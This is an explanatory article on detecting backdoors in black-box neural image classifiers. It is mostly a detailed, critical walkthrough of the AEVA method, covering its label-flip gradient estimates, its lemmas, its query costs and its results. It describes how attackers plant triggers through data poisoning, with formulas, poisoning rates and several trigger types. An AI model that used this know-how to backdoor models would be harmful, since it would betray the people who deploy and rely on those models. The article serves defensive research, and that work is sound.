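# Black-box backdoor detection for neural classifiers: adversarial extreme-value analysis (AEVA) and scaled prediction consistency (SCALE-UP)

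## What is a backdoored classifier, and what can queries show a defender?

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit". Most image classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit a set of labelled examples. A backdoored classifier is one that an attacker has trained or altered to behave normally unless its input contains a hidden pattern, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the classifier gives a label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target label.

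Backdoor detection means finding backdoored models or catching inputs that carry a trigger. In the black-box setting, the defender can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. AEVA and SCALE-UP are methods for the most restricted case, where the model returns only a label. AEVA checks whether a model is backdoored, while SCALE-UP checks whether a single input carries a trigger.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the threat in the form that most later work adopts. Training a large network is expensive, so people pay someone else to do it or download a finished model, and in both cases a stranger has controlled the weights. They built a detector for US traffic signs that identified about 90% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified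 it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A buyer who tests such a model on held-out ordinary images will find nothing wrong with it. On unmarked signs, the detector's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. For handwritten digits, the backdoor raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some runs the rate was slightly lower.

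### How poisoned training data creates a backdoor

The usual way in is through the training data. The attacker takes some clean images, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the target label and mixes them back into the training set. For most triggers one formula describes the change to the image:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Here x is the clean image, t is an image containing the trigger pattern, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The original pixel stays where m is 0, and the trigger replaces it where m is 1. Values in between mix the two. For example, if m is 0.2, a grey pixel of brightness 0.5 under a white trigger pixel of brightness 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. For a solid 4×4 patch in the corner of a 32×32 image, m is 1 at 16 pixels and 0 at the other 1,008, so the patch covers 1.6% of the image.

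Training then proceeds as it always does. The procedure looks for weights that make the total error small, and the total now has two parts:

(error on clean images with their true labels) + (error on poisoned images with the target label)

The network learns to detect the patch from the training data alone. The poisoned images show dogs, ships and lorries, all labelled "aeroplane", and the patch is the only feature they share. Weights that respond to the patch reduce the loss on the poisoned images while barely raising the loss on the clean ones. Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the first layer of their digit classifier responded specifically to the trigger.

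An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning very little of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added to a collection of around 600,000 face images 57 pictures of people with a certain pair of purple sunglasses pasted on. The face recogniser then identified more than 90% of faces in those sunglasses as the person the researchers had chosen.

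That last figure is an attack success rate (ASR), the standard measure of how well a backdoor works. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as the share of test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target label once they carry the trigger. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them aeroplanes, and the target label is "aeroplane". The attacker puts the trigger on the other 9,000, and the model classifies 8,910 of them as aeroplanes. The ASR is 8,910 / 9,000 = 99%. If the real aeroplanes were included, a model unaffected by the trigger would still score about 10%. Conventions differ between papers (Chen and colleagues count a success only if the model gives the target label a probability above 0.85), so small differences in published ASRs mean little.

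### Triggers, from patches to warped images

Most experiments start with the square patch trigger from *BadNets*. A blended trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Chen and colleagues, for example, used a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise. A watermark trigger similarly overlays text or a logo on the image.

Anyone who inspects the training set may discover these attacks by noticing, for example, a frog labelled "aeroplane". A label-consistent attack avoids this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. Simply adding the trigger to those images works poorly, because the network can learn to recognise a bird without relying on the patch. Turner and colleagues found that even with 25% poisoning, only one class passed 50% attack success. They therefore distorted the images slightly before adding the trigger, so that the labels still looked right to a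 person but the trigger was easier for the network to learn than the image's own features.

A physical trigger is an object in front of the camera, such as Chen's glasses or the Post-it note. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tests seven everyday objects as triggers. The object's position varies between photos, which makes the attack less reliable. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues moved a 3×3 patch by two or three pixels, and the ASR fell from 100% to below 50%. When they randomly flipped, shrank and shifted the poisoned images during training, printed and photographed images still set off the backdoor. They also found that dimming the patch weakened the attack but brightening it did not, an asymmetry that SCALE-UP later used.

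Some newer triggers have no fixed pattern. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) adds nothing to the image but warps all of it very slightly, along a smooth field of small displacements. The ASR was close to 100% on all four data sets, and people asked to tell altered images from originals got 28% wrong, against less than 8% for each of four older triggers. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ISSBA, in which a second neural network hides the same short text string in each picture as invisible noise that differs from picture to picture. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) describes the input-aware attack (IAD), which trains a generator to draw a new trigger for every image and trains the classifier to ignore a trigger drawn for a different one. The attack almost always succeeded with the matching trigger, but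 when the trigger came from another image, the classifier still gave the correct label for 88% to 97% of images.

In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) write all of this as x′ = x + g(x), where g is whatever change the attacker makes to the image x. This looser formula is a fair description of the defender's problem, because a detector designed for a small mask and one fixed t isn't guaranteed to detect other kinds of change.

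### What the defender can see

The difficulty of detecting a backdoor depends first on what the defender can examine. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) sorts the cases by who trains the model. If a company trains its own model on images gathered from the internet, the attacker may have planted some of them, but the company can inspect the data. If the attacker trains the model, the user can check only the finished model and the inputs passed through it, and may or may not have access to the model's internals.

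| Access | What the defender can examine | Who is typically in this position |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The images and labels themselves | A company that trains its own model |
| Weights | Everything inside the network | Someone who has downloaded the model file |
| Probabilities (soft-label) | A probability for every label, for each query | A customer whose prediction service returns scores |
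| Labels only (hard-label) | The winning label, for each query | A customer whose service returns just the answer, or the owner of a device with the model sealed inside |

The last two rows are both black-box access. Some real cases don't fit a single row. HTell, the detector in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), requires the model file because it feeds random noise directly into the network's final layers, but like a black-box method it computes no gradients, and it needs no data. Most commercial language-model services fall between full probabilities and bare labels because, according to *ConfGuard* (2025), they return probabilities for only the few most likely next words.

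Assuming that a defender sees only labels rules out a lot of useful information, so the assumption needs some defence. It holds for the customer of a prediction service, because the company keeps the model on its own servers. It is harder to justify for downloaded models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), which deals with language models, assumes a defender who has taken a model from a public repository and can only give it inputs and observe its answers. Such a defender usually has no training data and no trusted original to compare with, but does have the weights. They lack the expertise to use the weights, which a detector packaged by someone else could supply.

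### Judging a model and judging an input

Model-level detection determines whether a model has a backdoor, and often which label is the target. A defender can do it once, before deploying the model, so it can take hours. Input-level detection determines whether a particular input is poisoned. It must be quick because it runs on every input as it arrives. Guo and colleagues compare the role of SCALE-UP, an input-level method, to that of a firewall.

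The input-level defender has one large advantage because, during an attack, the image being checked contains the trigger. The model-level defender has to find signs of a trigger they have never seen, using only clean images or none. If the model is clean, however, an input-level detector can only raise false alarms.

Researchers measure those alarms with the false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean cases that a detector flags. If it flags 50 of 1,000 clean images, the FPR is 5%. For a model-level detector, the cases are models, so 3 alarms on 30 clean models give an FPR of 10%. The defender can lower the FPR by setting a stricter threshold, but the detector then misses more attacks.

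Papers often compare detectors by AUROC, which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random poisoned input a higher score than a random clean one. Suppose three poisoned images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two clean images score 0.5 and 0.3. The poisoned image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

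### Trigger inversion, and why it needs gradients

With the weights in hand, a model-level defender can try to work out the trigger from the model. This is trigger inversion, and the method that established it comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. They take each label y in turn, treat it as a possible target, and look for the smallest patch that would send every clean image to it. In symbols, they choose m and t to minimise

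error(f((1 − m) · x + m · t), y) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f is the classifier, the first term is small when images with the candidate trigger get the label y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, which stands for the size of the patch. The number λ sets the balance between the two, and the program adjusts it along the way so that the candidate works on more than 99% of the images.

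The target label in a backdoored network should need an unusually small trigger. In a clean network, getting every picture of a dog, ship or lorry classified as "aeroplane" takes a big change, because the patch has to outweigh the rest of the picture. A backdoored network contains a shortcut built by the attacker, so the smallest patch that works for the target label can be no larger than the real trigger, which the attacker had good reason to keep small.

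Wang and colleagues decide whether a trigger is "unusually small" using the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort. Suppose a model has five labels, and the smallest triggers for them have sizes 12, 50, 54, 58 and 60. The median is 54, and the distances from it are 42, 4, 0, 4 and 6. The median of those distances, the MAD, is 4. Multiplying the MAD by a conventional factor of 1.4826 makes it comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution, so the first label's anomaly index is 42 / (4 × 1.4826), or about 7.1. A label counts as a target if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

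In their tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean counterparts stayed below 2. The recovered triggers were often close to the originals, with masks of size 12.00 for handwritten digits and 14.71 for traffic signs, against a true size of 16 in both cases. For one face recogniser, however, the search found a working trigger of size 311 in a different part of the image from the attacker's, which had a size of 3,481. The outlier test also flagged some labels wrongly. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the real target along with 23 people who were not targets. Scanning every label in that model took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per label.

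The newer triggers violate the assumption that a single small patch works on every image. IAD has no such patch for Neural Cleanse to find, and Nguyen and Tran report that their models passed the test easily. Neural Cleanse detected the first version of WaNet because the network had learned pixel-level traces of the warping. Nguyen and Tran had to add training images with the wrong warp and the right label before the network learned the warp itself.

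A defender who sees only labels runs into a problem earlier, when searching for the mask and pattern. On a 32×32 colour image, the mask has 1,024 entries and the pattern 3,072, so the search has to set 4,096 numbers. Neural Cleanse does this by gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient, which describes how the error would respond to a tiny change in each number, and then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Computing the gradient exactly means working backwards through the network layer by layer, which requires the weights. Gradient descent is also the reason the mask may hold any value from 0 to 1, since an entry that can only be on or off can't change by a tiny amount.

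A defender who can't compute the gradient can estimate it from the model's output probabilities. If a small random change to the candidate trigger raises the probability of "aeroplane" from 0.020 to 0.023, the defender knows the change helped, and many such trials together give an estimate of the gradient. The detector B3D uses probabilities this way. DeepInspect needs the model's weights, although it is also called black-box.

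With labels only, the same trial gives "dog" both before and after. The label changes only at the boundary between classes, so nearly every estimated slope is zero, and queries give useful information only right beside a boundary. A defender can bring a single image there, for example by mixing it step by step with a picture of an aeroplane until the label flips. Trigger inversion is much harder because, as Guo, Li and Liu (2021) point out in *AEVA*, every image with the candidate trigger on it has to lie close to the boundary of the target class. One shared patch would have to bring images of a dog, a ship and a lorry to that boundary, and the labels give hardly any information about how to find such a patch. AEVA instead replaces the search for a trigger with a search that labels can guide.

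## How does AEVA find a target label from predicted labels alone?

AEVA tests a suspected label without reconstructing the trigger. It takes clean images one at a time, finds a small change, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes the network assign the image that label, and measures how the change spreads over the pixels. Every ordinary network has such perturbations: adding the right faint speckle to a photograph of a dog makes the network label it "aeroplane", though any person still sees a dog. In *AEVA*, Guo and colleagues found that when the label is the target of a backdoor, much of the perturbation often collects on the few pixels where the attacker's patch would go, even though the search has no information about the patch. They named this spike the adversarial singularity phenomenon. The rest of the method measures such spikes using only the network's predicted labels.

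### A separate perturbation for each image

Neural Cleanse searches for one mask and one pattern that work on all images together. AEVA drops the mask. It adds to the image x a perturbation μ, an array of positive and negative numbers of the same size as the image, and tries to make this quantity small:

error(f(x + μ), y) + λ · |μ|

Here |μ| is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in μ, and the other symbols mean what they did for Neural Cleanse.

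Guo and colleagues write this objective in two ways. Their derivation uses a single μ for every image, which keeps it close to the idea of a trigger, while their algorithm gives each image its own μ. The search can then work with labels alone, because the defender has to bring only one image at a time to the boundary between classes. However, finding a small change that makes the network label one dog an aeroplane doesn't show that the network has a backdoor, since such changes exist for clean networks too. The evidence has to come entirely from the shape of the change, whereas a single small change that worked on every dog, ship and lorry would be strong evidence by itself.

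### Estimating the gradient from label flips

Suppose the defender is testing the label "aeroplane" and starts from a picture of a dog, x. They also need a real photograph of an aeroplane, v. (AEVA assumes a defender with 40 clean images of every class.) They mix the two:

(1 − α) · x + α · v

At α = 0 the mixture is the dog image, and at α = 1 it is the aeroplane image. The label flips somewhere in between, and the defender finds that point by binary search. If α = 0.5 still gives "dog", the defender tries 0.75. If that gives "aeroplane", they try 0.625, and so on, halving the interval with each query. Guo and colleagues take this step from an algorithm for fooling classifiers that output only labels, which *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes in full. Under the original algorithm's stopping rule, a 32×32 colour image needs about 18 queries.

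Once the mixture is beside the boundary, the defender adds a tiny pattern of random noise, u, to it and records s = +1 if the model answers "aeroplane" and s = −1 if it gives any other answer. A pattern that tips the mixture over to "aeroplane" probably points, at least partly, in a direction that raises the aeroplane probability. Averaging over N patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

g = (s₁ · u₁ + s₂ · u₂ + … + s_N · u_N) / N

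Take an image of just two pixels, in which only the brightness of the left pixel affects the answer, so the true gradient points along (1, 0). The defender tries four noise patterns:

| Noise pattern u | Model's answer | s | s · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | aeroplane | +1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | dog | −1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | aeroplane | +1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | dog | −1 | (0.8, 0.6) |

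The average of the last column is (0.7, −0.1), which points in almost exactly the right direction because the left pixel's contributions add up while the right pixel's nearly cancel. In practice the mixture never sits exactly on the boundary, so one answer comes up more often than the other. To reduce the noise from this imbalance, AEVA subtracts the average s value from each s value before multiplying.

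Each query therefore yields one bit, whether the predicted label is "aeroplane". If the model predicts "bird" for one noise pattern and "dog" for another, AEVA discards the difference. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) constructs families of models for which the discarded information would let a defender make many fewer queries.

Chen and colleagues prove that, as the noise gets smaller, the direction of the expected value of g approaches that of the true gradient. But the expected value is an average over infinitely many noise patterns, and AEVA uses 200. For a finite number N of patterns, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, give the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient as c · √(N/d), where d is the count of numbers in the image and c lies between 2/π and 1. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right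 angles. A 32×32 colour image has d = 3,072, so 200 patterns give an expected cosine of only 0.16 to 0.26, or an angle of 75 to 81 degrees, which means that a single estimate is mostly noise.

Noise in the gradient estimates is a problem for AEVA because it reads the largest value off the map, and noise can produce large values too. It would matter less if AEVA only needed to fool the model, since many poor steps in roughly the right direction can still do that. Suppose the true gradient lies entirely on a 4×4 colour patch, spread equally over its 48 numbers, and each estimate has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with the true gradient. The signal at each of the 48 places is then about 0.03. The noise is typically about 0.018 across the map, but the largest of its 3,072 values will be about 0.06, so after one step the highest point may well lie outside the patch. If the gradient stayed the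 same for ten steps, the signal at each place would add up to 0.29, while the noise would partly cancel and peak at about 0.20. Whether a spike is visible therefore depends heavily on the number of steps.

HopSkipJumpAttack does repeat the cycle. It steps from the boundary along the estimated gradient, halves the step if the label is no longer "aeroplane", and then searches back towards the original dog for a nearer point on the boundary. The repetition has a further job, because at the first crossing the change to the dog is α · (v − x), a ghost of the aeroplane photograph over the whole frame. Later cycles have to remove it. Chen and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, with a randomly chosen wrong label for each image. After 1,000 queries the median distance between the original and the altered image was 2.53, after 5,000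 it was 0.41, and after 20,000 it was 0.21. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.)

### From peaks to a verdict

The finished perturbation is the adversarial map of one image, and its largest value is that image's adversarial peak. On CIFAR-10, the defender computes the peaks of 40 dog images for the label "aeroplane" and keeps the largest, which is the global adversarial peak (GAP) for dogs. They do the same for the other eight non-aeroplane classes and add up the nine GAPs to get the score of the label "aeroplane". They score the other nine labels the same way.

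Taking the maximum within each class makes sense if only some images show the spike. Adding these maxima across classes favours a label with high peaks for many classes over a label with one unusually high peak from a single class. A trigger that works on any image should produce high peaks for many classes.

AEVA converts the scores into anomaly indices using the median absolute deviation (MAD), as Neural Cleanse does with trigger sizes. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it looks for unusually high values, and it flags any label with an index above 4.

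In the notes to their published code for *Detecting Backdoors in Black-box Neural Networks via Adversarial Extreme Value Analysis*, Guo, Li and Liu (2022) list the ten scores for a CIFAR-10 model with a 4×4 patch as its trigger. The target label scores 0.145, and the other nine range from 0.053 to 0.093. The median is 0.0671 and the MAD is 0.0063, so the target's index is 0.0782 / (1.4826 × 0.0063), or about 8.4. The next highest label is clean but has an index of 2.7, so Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2 would have flagged it too. A defender needs no other models to run AEVA, but Guo and colleagues chose its threshold of 4 by trying the detector on a separate set of backdoored and clean models.

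The factor 1.4826 assumes that the scores of clean labels follow a normal distribution. If they did, and the median and MAD were exact, a clean label's index would exceed 4 about three times in 100,000. But AEVA wrongly flags about 5% of clean CIFAR-10 models. A MAD computed from ten scores is a rough estimate, and an underestimate inflates every index for that model. The step also depends on most labels being clean. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no outlier if an attacker makes many labels into targets.

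### What the three lemmas establish

Guo and colleagues support the method with three lemmas. Lemma 1 is supposed to connect the new objective with trigger inversion, and Lemmas 2 and 3 are supposed to explain the spike.

Lemma 1 bounds how much a function can change when its input changes. If no single number in the input affects the function at a rate greater than C, then changing the input by h changes the function by at most C · |h|. To apply it, write μ = m · t and rearrange the formula for a poisoned image:

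(1 − m) · x + m · t = x + μ − m · x

The only difference between this and x + μ is the term m · x, the piece of the original picture under the patch. Pixel values don't exceed 1, so |m · x| is at most |m|, the number of masked pixels. Hence

error with the trigger ≤ error on x + μ + C · |m|

and Guo and colleagues propose to minimise the right-hand side in place of the left.

The inequality holds, but it is very loose. Suppose a trigger works perfectly and lowers the average error from E to nearly 0. The trigger changes each masked pixel by at most 1, so by Lemma 1 the drop is at most C · |m|, which means that C · |m| is at least E. The right-hand side therefore can't fall below E, even for the attacker's own trigger. At best, the bound guarantees that the error is no greater than it was without a trigger. A small value of the new objective may still accompany a working trigger, but Lemma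 1 doesn't guarantee this, and once each image has its own μ, there is no single trigger to which the bound could apply.

Guo and colleagues then replace |m| by the number of non-zero entries in μ, known as the L0 norm. This fails for dark triggers, because t and μ are both 0 wherever a trigger pixel is black, so the count for an entirely black patch is zero. Minimising an L0 norm is computationally intractable in general, so they replace it in turn with the L1 norm, the |μ| of the objective, which adds up the sizes of the entries. This second replacement matters more, because very different changes can have the same L1 norm. Changing 16 numbers by 0.5 each and changing 800 numbers by 0.01 each both give an L1 norm of 8, although the L0 norms are 16 and 800 and the highest peak is 50 times higher in the first case.

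For some linear problems, mathematicians have proved that minimizing the L1 norm finds the same sparse solution as minimizing the L0 norm, but those proofs don't cover neural networks. In a linear classifier, the change with the smallest L1 norm that moves a score by a fixed amount is entirely on the pixel with the largest weight, at least until that pixel reaches full brightness. An exact solution would therefore show a spike for every label, whether or not the model has a backdoor. AEVA probably doesn't come near an exact solution, because the only step Guo and colleagues describe for controlling the L1 norm is dividing the estimated gradient by it, which changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Any spike therefore most likely comes from the gradient of the model itself.

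Lemma 2 is about that gradient in a linear model trained by least squares on clean and poisoned examples. As the number of poisoned examples tends to infinity, the share of the adversarial perturbation that falls outside the trigger tends to zero. A two-pixel example illustrates the argument. The content pixel is +1 or −1, and its value is also the correct label. The trigger pixel is 0 in clean images and 1 in poisoned ones, which all have the label 1 whatever their content. Least squares then gives the trigger pixel a weight of 1 and the content pixel a weight equal to the share of clean examples in the training set. The gradient is proportional to the weights, so the perturbation is divided between the pixels in the same ratio.

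In AEVA's experiments about 10% of the training data carried the trigger. At that level the two-pixel model has weights of 0.9 and 1, and the trigger pixel gets 53% of the perturbation. For it to get 99%, 99% of the examples must be poisoned, and by then the content weight is 0.01. In the limit it is zero and the model ignores what is in the picture. Lemma 2 is exact, in other words, only for a model that can no longer do its ordinary job, which is the one thing a backdoored model has to be able to do. The backdoored CIFAR-10 networks that Guo and colleagues trained kept an accuracy of at least 90% on clean images. (The proof also inverts a matrix that has no inverse once the trigger covers more than one pixel, but the conclusion survives a repair.)

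Lemma 3 moves closer to neural networks, or tries to. Researchers have shown that an infinitely wide network behaves like a kernel method, which labels a new image by its similarity to the training images. Guo and colleagues analyse a kernel classifier with several classes, in which the probability of the target label is a weighted average over the training set:

(similarity to target-class and poisoned images) / (similarity to all training images)

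The theory of wide networks yields a least-squares kernel method rather than this one, so the link to real networks is incomplete. The limit also causes the same problem as in Lemma 2. As the number of poisoned images goes to infinity, their terms dominate both the numerator and the denominator, so the fraction tends to 1 for every input and the classifier labels everything "aeroplane".

Lemma 3 also shows only that the *expected* perturbation outside the trigger tends to zero, which still allows large changes that cancel on average. In one of the proof's two cases, each pixel outside the patch moves to the average brightness of the data. If brightness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, these pixels move by 0.25 on average, with dark ones getting brighter and bright ones getting darker. For a white 4×4 patch on a 32×32 colour image, the patch's 48 values move by 0.5 on average and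 contribute 24 to the total change, while the other 3,024 values contribute 756. The patch then accounts for only about 3% of the perturbation, even though Lemma 3 holds exactly.

Guo and colleagues offer the lemmas as intuition and acknowledge that these don't cover deep networks. Their main evidence for the spike is experimental. They trained a ResNet-44, a common type of image network with 44 layers, on CIFAR-10 with a 4×4 patch as the trigger. The perturbations for the target label were sharply concentrated, while those for a clean label were not.

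### How much extreme value theory AEVA uses

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, such as the worst flood in a century. Its central theorem is about the largest of many independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum settles down at all as the number of draws grows, after suitable rescaling, it settles to a member of one family:

G(z) = exp(−(1 + ξ(z − a)/b)^(−1/ξ))

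Here a is the location, b is the scale, and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. For ξ = 0, the formula takes its limiting form. An engineer can fit these three numbers to a river's highest water level each year and estimate how often the river will reach a level higher than any yet seen.

AEVA fits no such distribution, despite its name. One could imagine a version that did, by fitting G to the peaks of clean labels and working out how improbable the suspicious one is. Guo and colleagues use only the multiplication rule. If each of k independent peaks stays below a threshold T with probability p, then

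P(the largest peak is below T) = p^k

The AEVA paper estimates p, the probability that a target-label peak stays below T, from 1,000 adversarial maps of the ResNet-44. With T set to the largest peak of any clean label, 47% of the target label's peaks stayed below it, so one image reveals the target label only 53% of the time. With six images, the chance that all the peaks stay below T is 0.47^6, or about 0.01, from which the paper derives a success rate of 99%.

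AEVA gets 7 to 13% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models wrong, depending on the attack. That is far higher than the predicted failure rate of 0.47^40, or about 10^−13, where 40 is the number of images AEVA uses per class.

The failure rate is a rate over models, and the peaks within a model have a common cause, so they can't be treated as independent. Independence is a reasonable approximation when the model is fixed and the dogs are chosen at random. If 39 dogs have produced no high peak, the most likely explanation is that this network doesn't show the spike and that the fortieth dog won't produce one either. Suppose that in one backdoored model out of ten no image ever passes T, and in the others each image stays below it with probability 0.41. Over all models together, 47% of the peaks are still below T, but the chance of missing a backdoor is 10.4% with six images and 10.0% with 40. More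 images help only with the models in which some images pass T. Guo and colleagues took their 47% from a single network, and no number of images from one network can show how p varies between networks.

The 47% may be too low even for that network. The AEVA paper describes this stage of the work as white-box, meaning the defender can compute exact gradients. A defender who sees only labels has to estimate the gradients, and those estimates are mostly noise.

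The threshold T is also not a reliable upper limit for clean peaks, because it was the highest clean peak in one sample, and larger samples tend to have higher maxima. A full run on a ten-class model produces 3,240 maps for the nine clean labels. If the original sample had 1,000 clean maps and the new ones came from the same distribution, there would be a 76% chance that at least one new peak was higher than T.

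Finally, the formula describes a test that AEVA doesn't carry out, because AEVA never compares a peak with T. Suppose an ordinary GAP is 0.20, so an ordinary score over nine classes is 1.80, and the MAD of the scores is 0.10. If T is 0.45 and dogs yield one peak of 0.50, that counts as a success under the formula. But the label's score is then 0.50 + 8 × 0.20 = 2.10, and its anomaly index is 2.0, which is too low for AEVA to flag. AEVA can also fail by flagging too many labels, because Guo and colleagues count a backdoored model as correctly identified only if AEVA flags the target label and no other.

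The AEVA paper's own results on sample size agree poorly with the formula. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, AEVA needed 32 images per class to reach its best performance, although by the formula six should have been enough for 99%.

### What a scan costs in queries

For each label it tests, AEVA computes a separate perturbation for each of 40 images from every other class. On CIFAR-10 that makes 10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 perturbations. Each gradient estimate takes 200 queries, so one gradient step for all of them takes 720,000 queries, not counting the binary searches. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of labels.

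| Data set | Labels | Perturbations | Queries per gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3,600 | 720,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 396,000 | 79.2 million |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 1,592,000 | 318.4 million |

The paper doesn't give the number of steps, so the total number of queries is uncertain. With HopSkipJumpAttack, Chen and colleagues needed 2,000 to 5,000 queries per image to make a classifier assign a chosen label to most CIFAR images, using changes too small to notice easily. At that rate, 3,600 perturbations would take roughly 7 to 18 million queries, although AEVA may stop earlier or later.

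If the model is sealed inside a device that the defender owns, AEVA's queries only take time. A prediction service may also charge for queries and limit their rate. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, one gradient step on a ten-class model takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, and ten steps take nearly three days. Chen and colleagues also warn that a service may treat a large number of nearly identical images as fraud and block the sender. AEVA sends many such images because its queries are those of an adversarial attack.

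Defenders can avoid some of AEVA's queries. Guo and colleagues found that on Tiny ImageNet AEVA still detected most backdoors when the defender had images from only eight classes, which would reduce the queries per gradient step from 318.4 million to 12.8 million. *REStore* (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024) avoids gradient estimation by treating a backdoor as a rare event to simulate, but its method cleans suspicious inputs and does not test whether the model has a backdoor.

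## How well does AEVA detect backdoors, and when does it miss them?

AEVA is right about more than 90% of models when the backdoor has one small trigger and one target label. It is much less accurate when the attacker uses a large trigger, several triggers or several targets, and it is hardly better than guessing on warping triggers.

### Results on small triggers

Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on 1,440 networks. For each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet, they trained 240 backdoored models and 240 clean ones, split evenly across five architectures (three ResNets and two DenseNets). Each backdoored model had one randomly chosen target label. Equal numbers of these models had the BadNets patch, a faint watermark, a label-consistent backdoor, and a trigger designed to be invisible (not ISSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image). The patch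 and the watermark were both 4×4 squares. About 10% of the training images carried a trigger, and every backdoor had an ASR of at least 96%.

The table gives the share of models that AEVA judged correctly. For a backdoored model, that means flagging the target label and no other.

| Models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 86.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Watermark | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
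| Label-consistent | 93.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Invisible | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| All backdoored | 91.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Clean | 95.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

The differences between attacks mean little. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch has the lowest figure, 86.7%, but the gap between that and 93.3% is only 4 models out of 60, which chance could easily produce. It would also be odd if this patch were the hardest trigger to detect on CIFAR-10, since Guo and colleagues first saw the spike there with BadNets. On Tiny ImageNet, the label-consistent attack has the lowest figure.

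The strict rule for backdoored models probably understates how well AEVA detects whether a model has a backdoor. AEVA failed on 20 of the 240 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and wrongly flagged a label in 11 of the 240 clean ones. If clean labels in backdoored models are wrongly flagged at the same rate, AEVA flagged at least one wrong label in about 10 of the 20 failures. In some of those, it may also have flagged the real target, and a defender would have been right to reject the model.

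Guo and colleagues also ran two white-box detectors on their models: Neural Cleanse, and DL-TND, a 2020 method that examines how the network responds internally to adversarial perturbations. These are the AUROCs for the BadNets patch:

| Data set | AEVA (labels only) | Neural Cleanse (weights) | DL-TND (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
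| Tiny ImageNet | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.999 |

The AEVA paper calls its performance comparable to that of white-box methods, which is fair for Neural Cleanse. AEVA equals or beats it for all four attacks on Tiny ImageNet, though it loses for three of the four on CIFAR-10. DL-TND is clearly better than both, so a defender who has the weights gives up a lot of accuracy by ignoring them. (The same comparison lists an accuracy of 91.5% for AEVA on BadNets and CIFAR-10, against 86.7% in the first table. The higher figure appears to average in the clean models.)

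AEVA does better on the data sets with more labels, even though the classifiers are less accurate there. One likely reason is that a label's score is a sum over all the other classes. If the peaks of different classes vary independently, the target's lead over the clean labels grows in proportion to the number of classes, while the random spread of the clean scores grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 9 other classes to 199 would then raise the target's anomaly index nearly fivefold. The median and MAD are also much steadier when computed from 200 scores than from ten.

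This advantage disappears if the defender has images from only a few classes. On Tiny ImageNet, AEVA still catches most backdoors with images from eight of the 200 classes, and it raises no false alarms on clean models. At 40 images per class, the defender needs 320 images instead of 8,000.

The shape of the trigger seems to matter less than its size. AEVA correctly classified 90% to 93% of the Tiny ImageNet models with three other trigger shapes, tested on 30 models per shape. It also identified the target in all ten CIFAR-10 models whose triggers consisted of scattered pixels, but with only ten models, a detector that misses one backdoor in four would still catch them all about 6% of the time.

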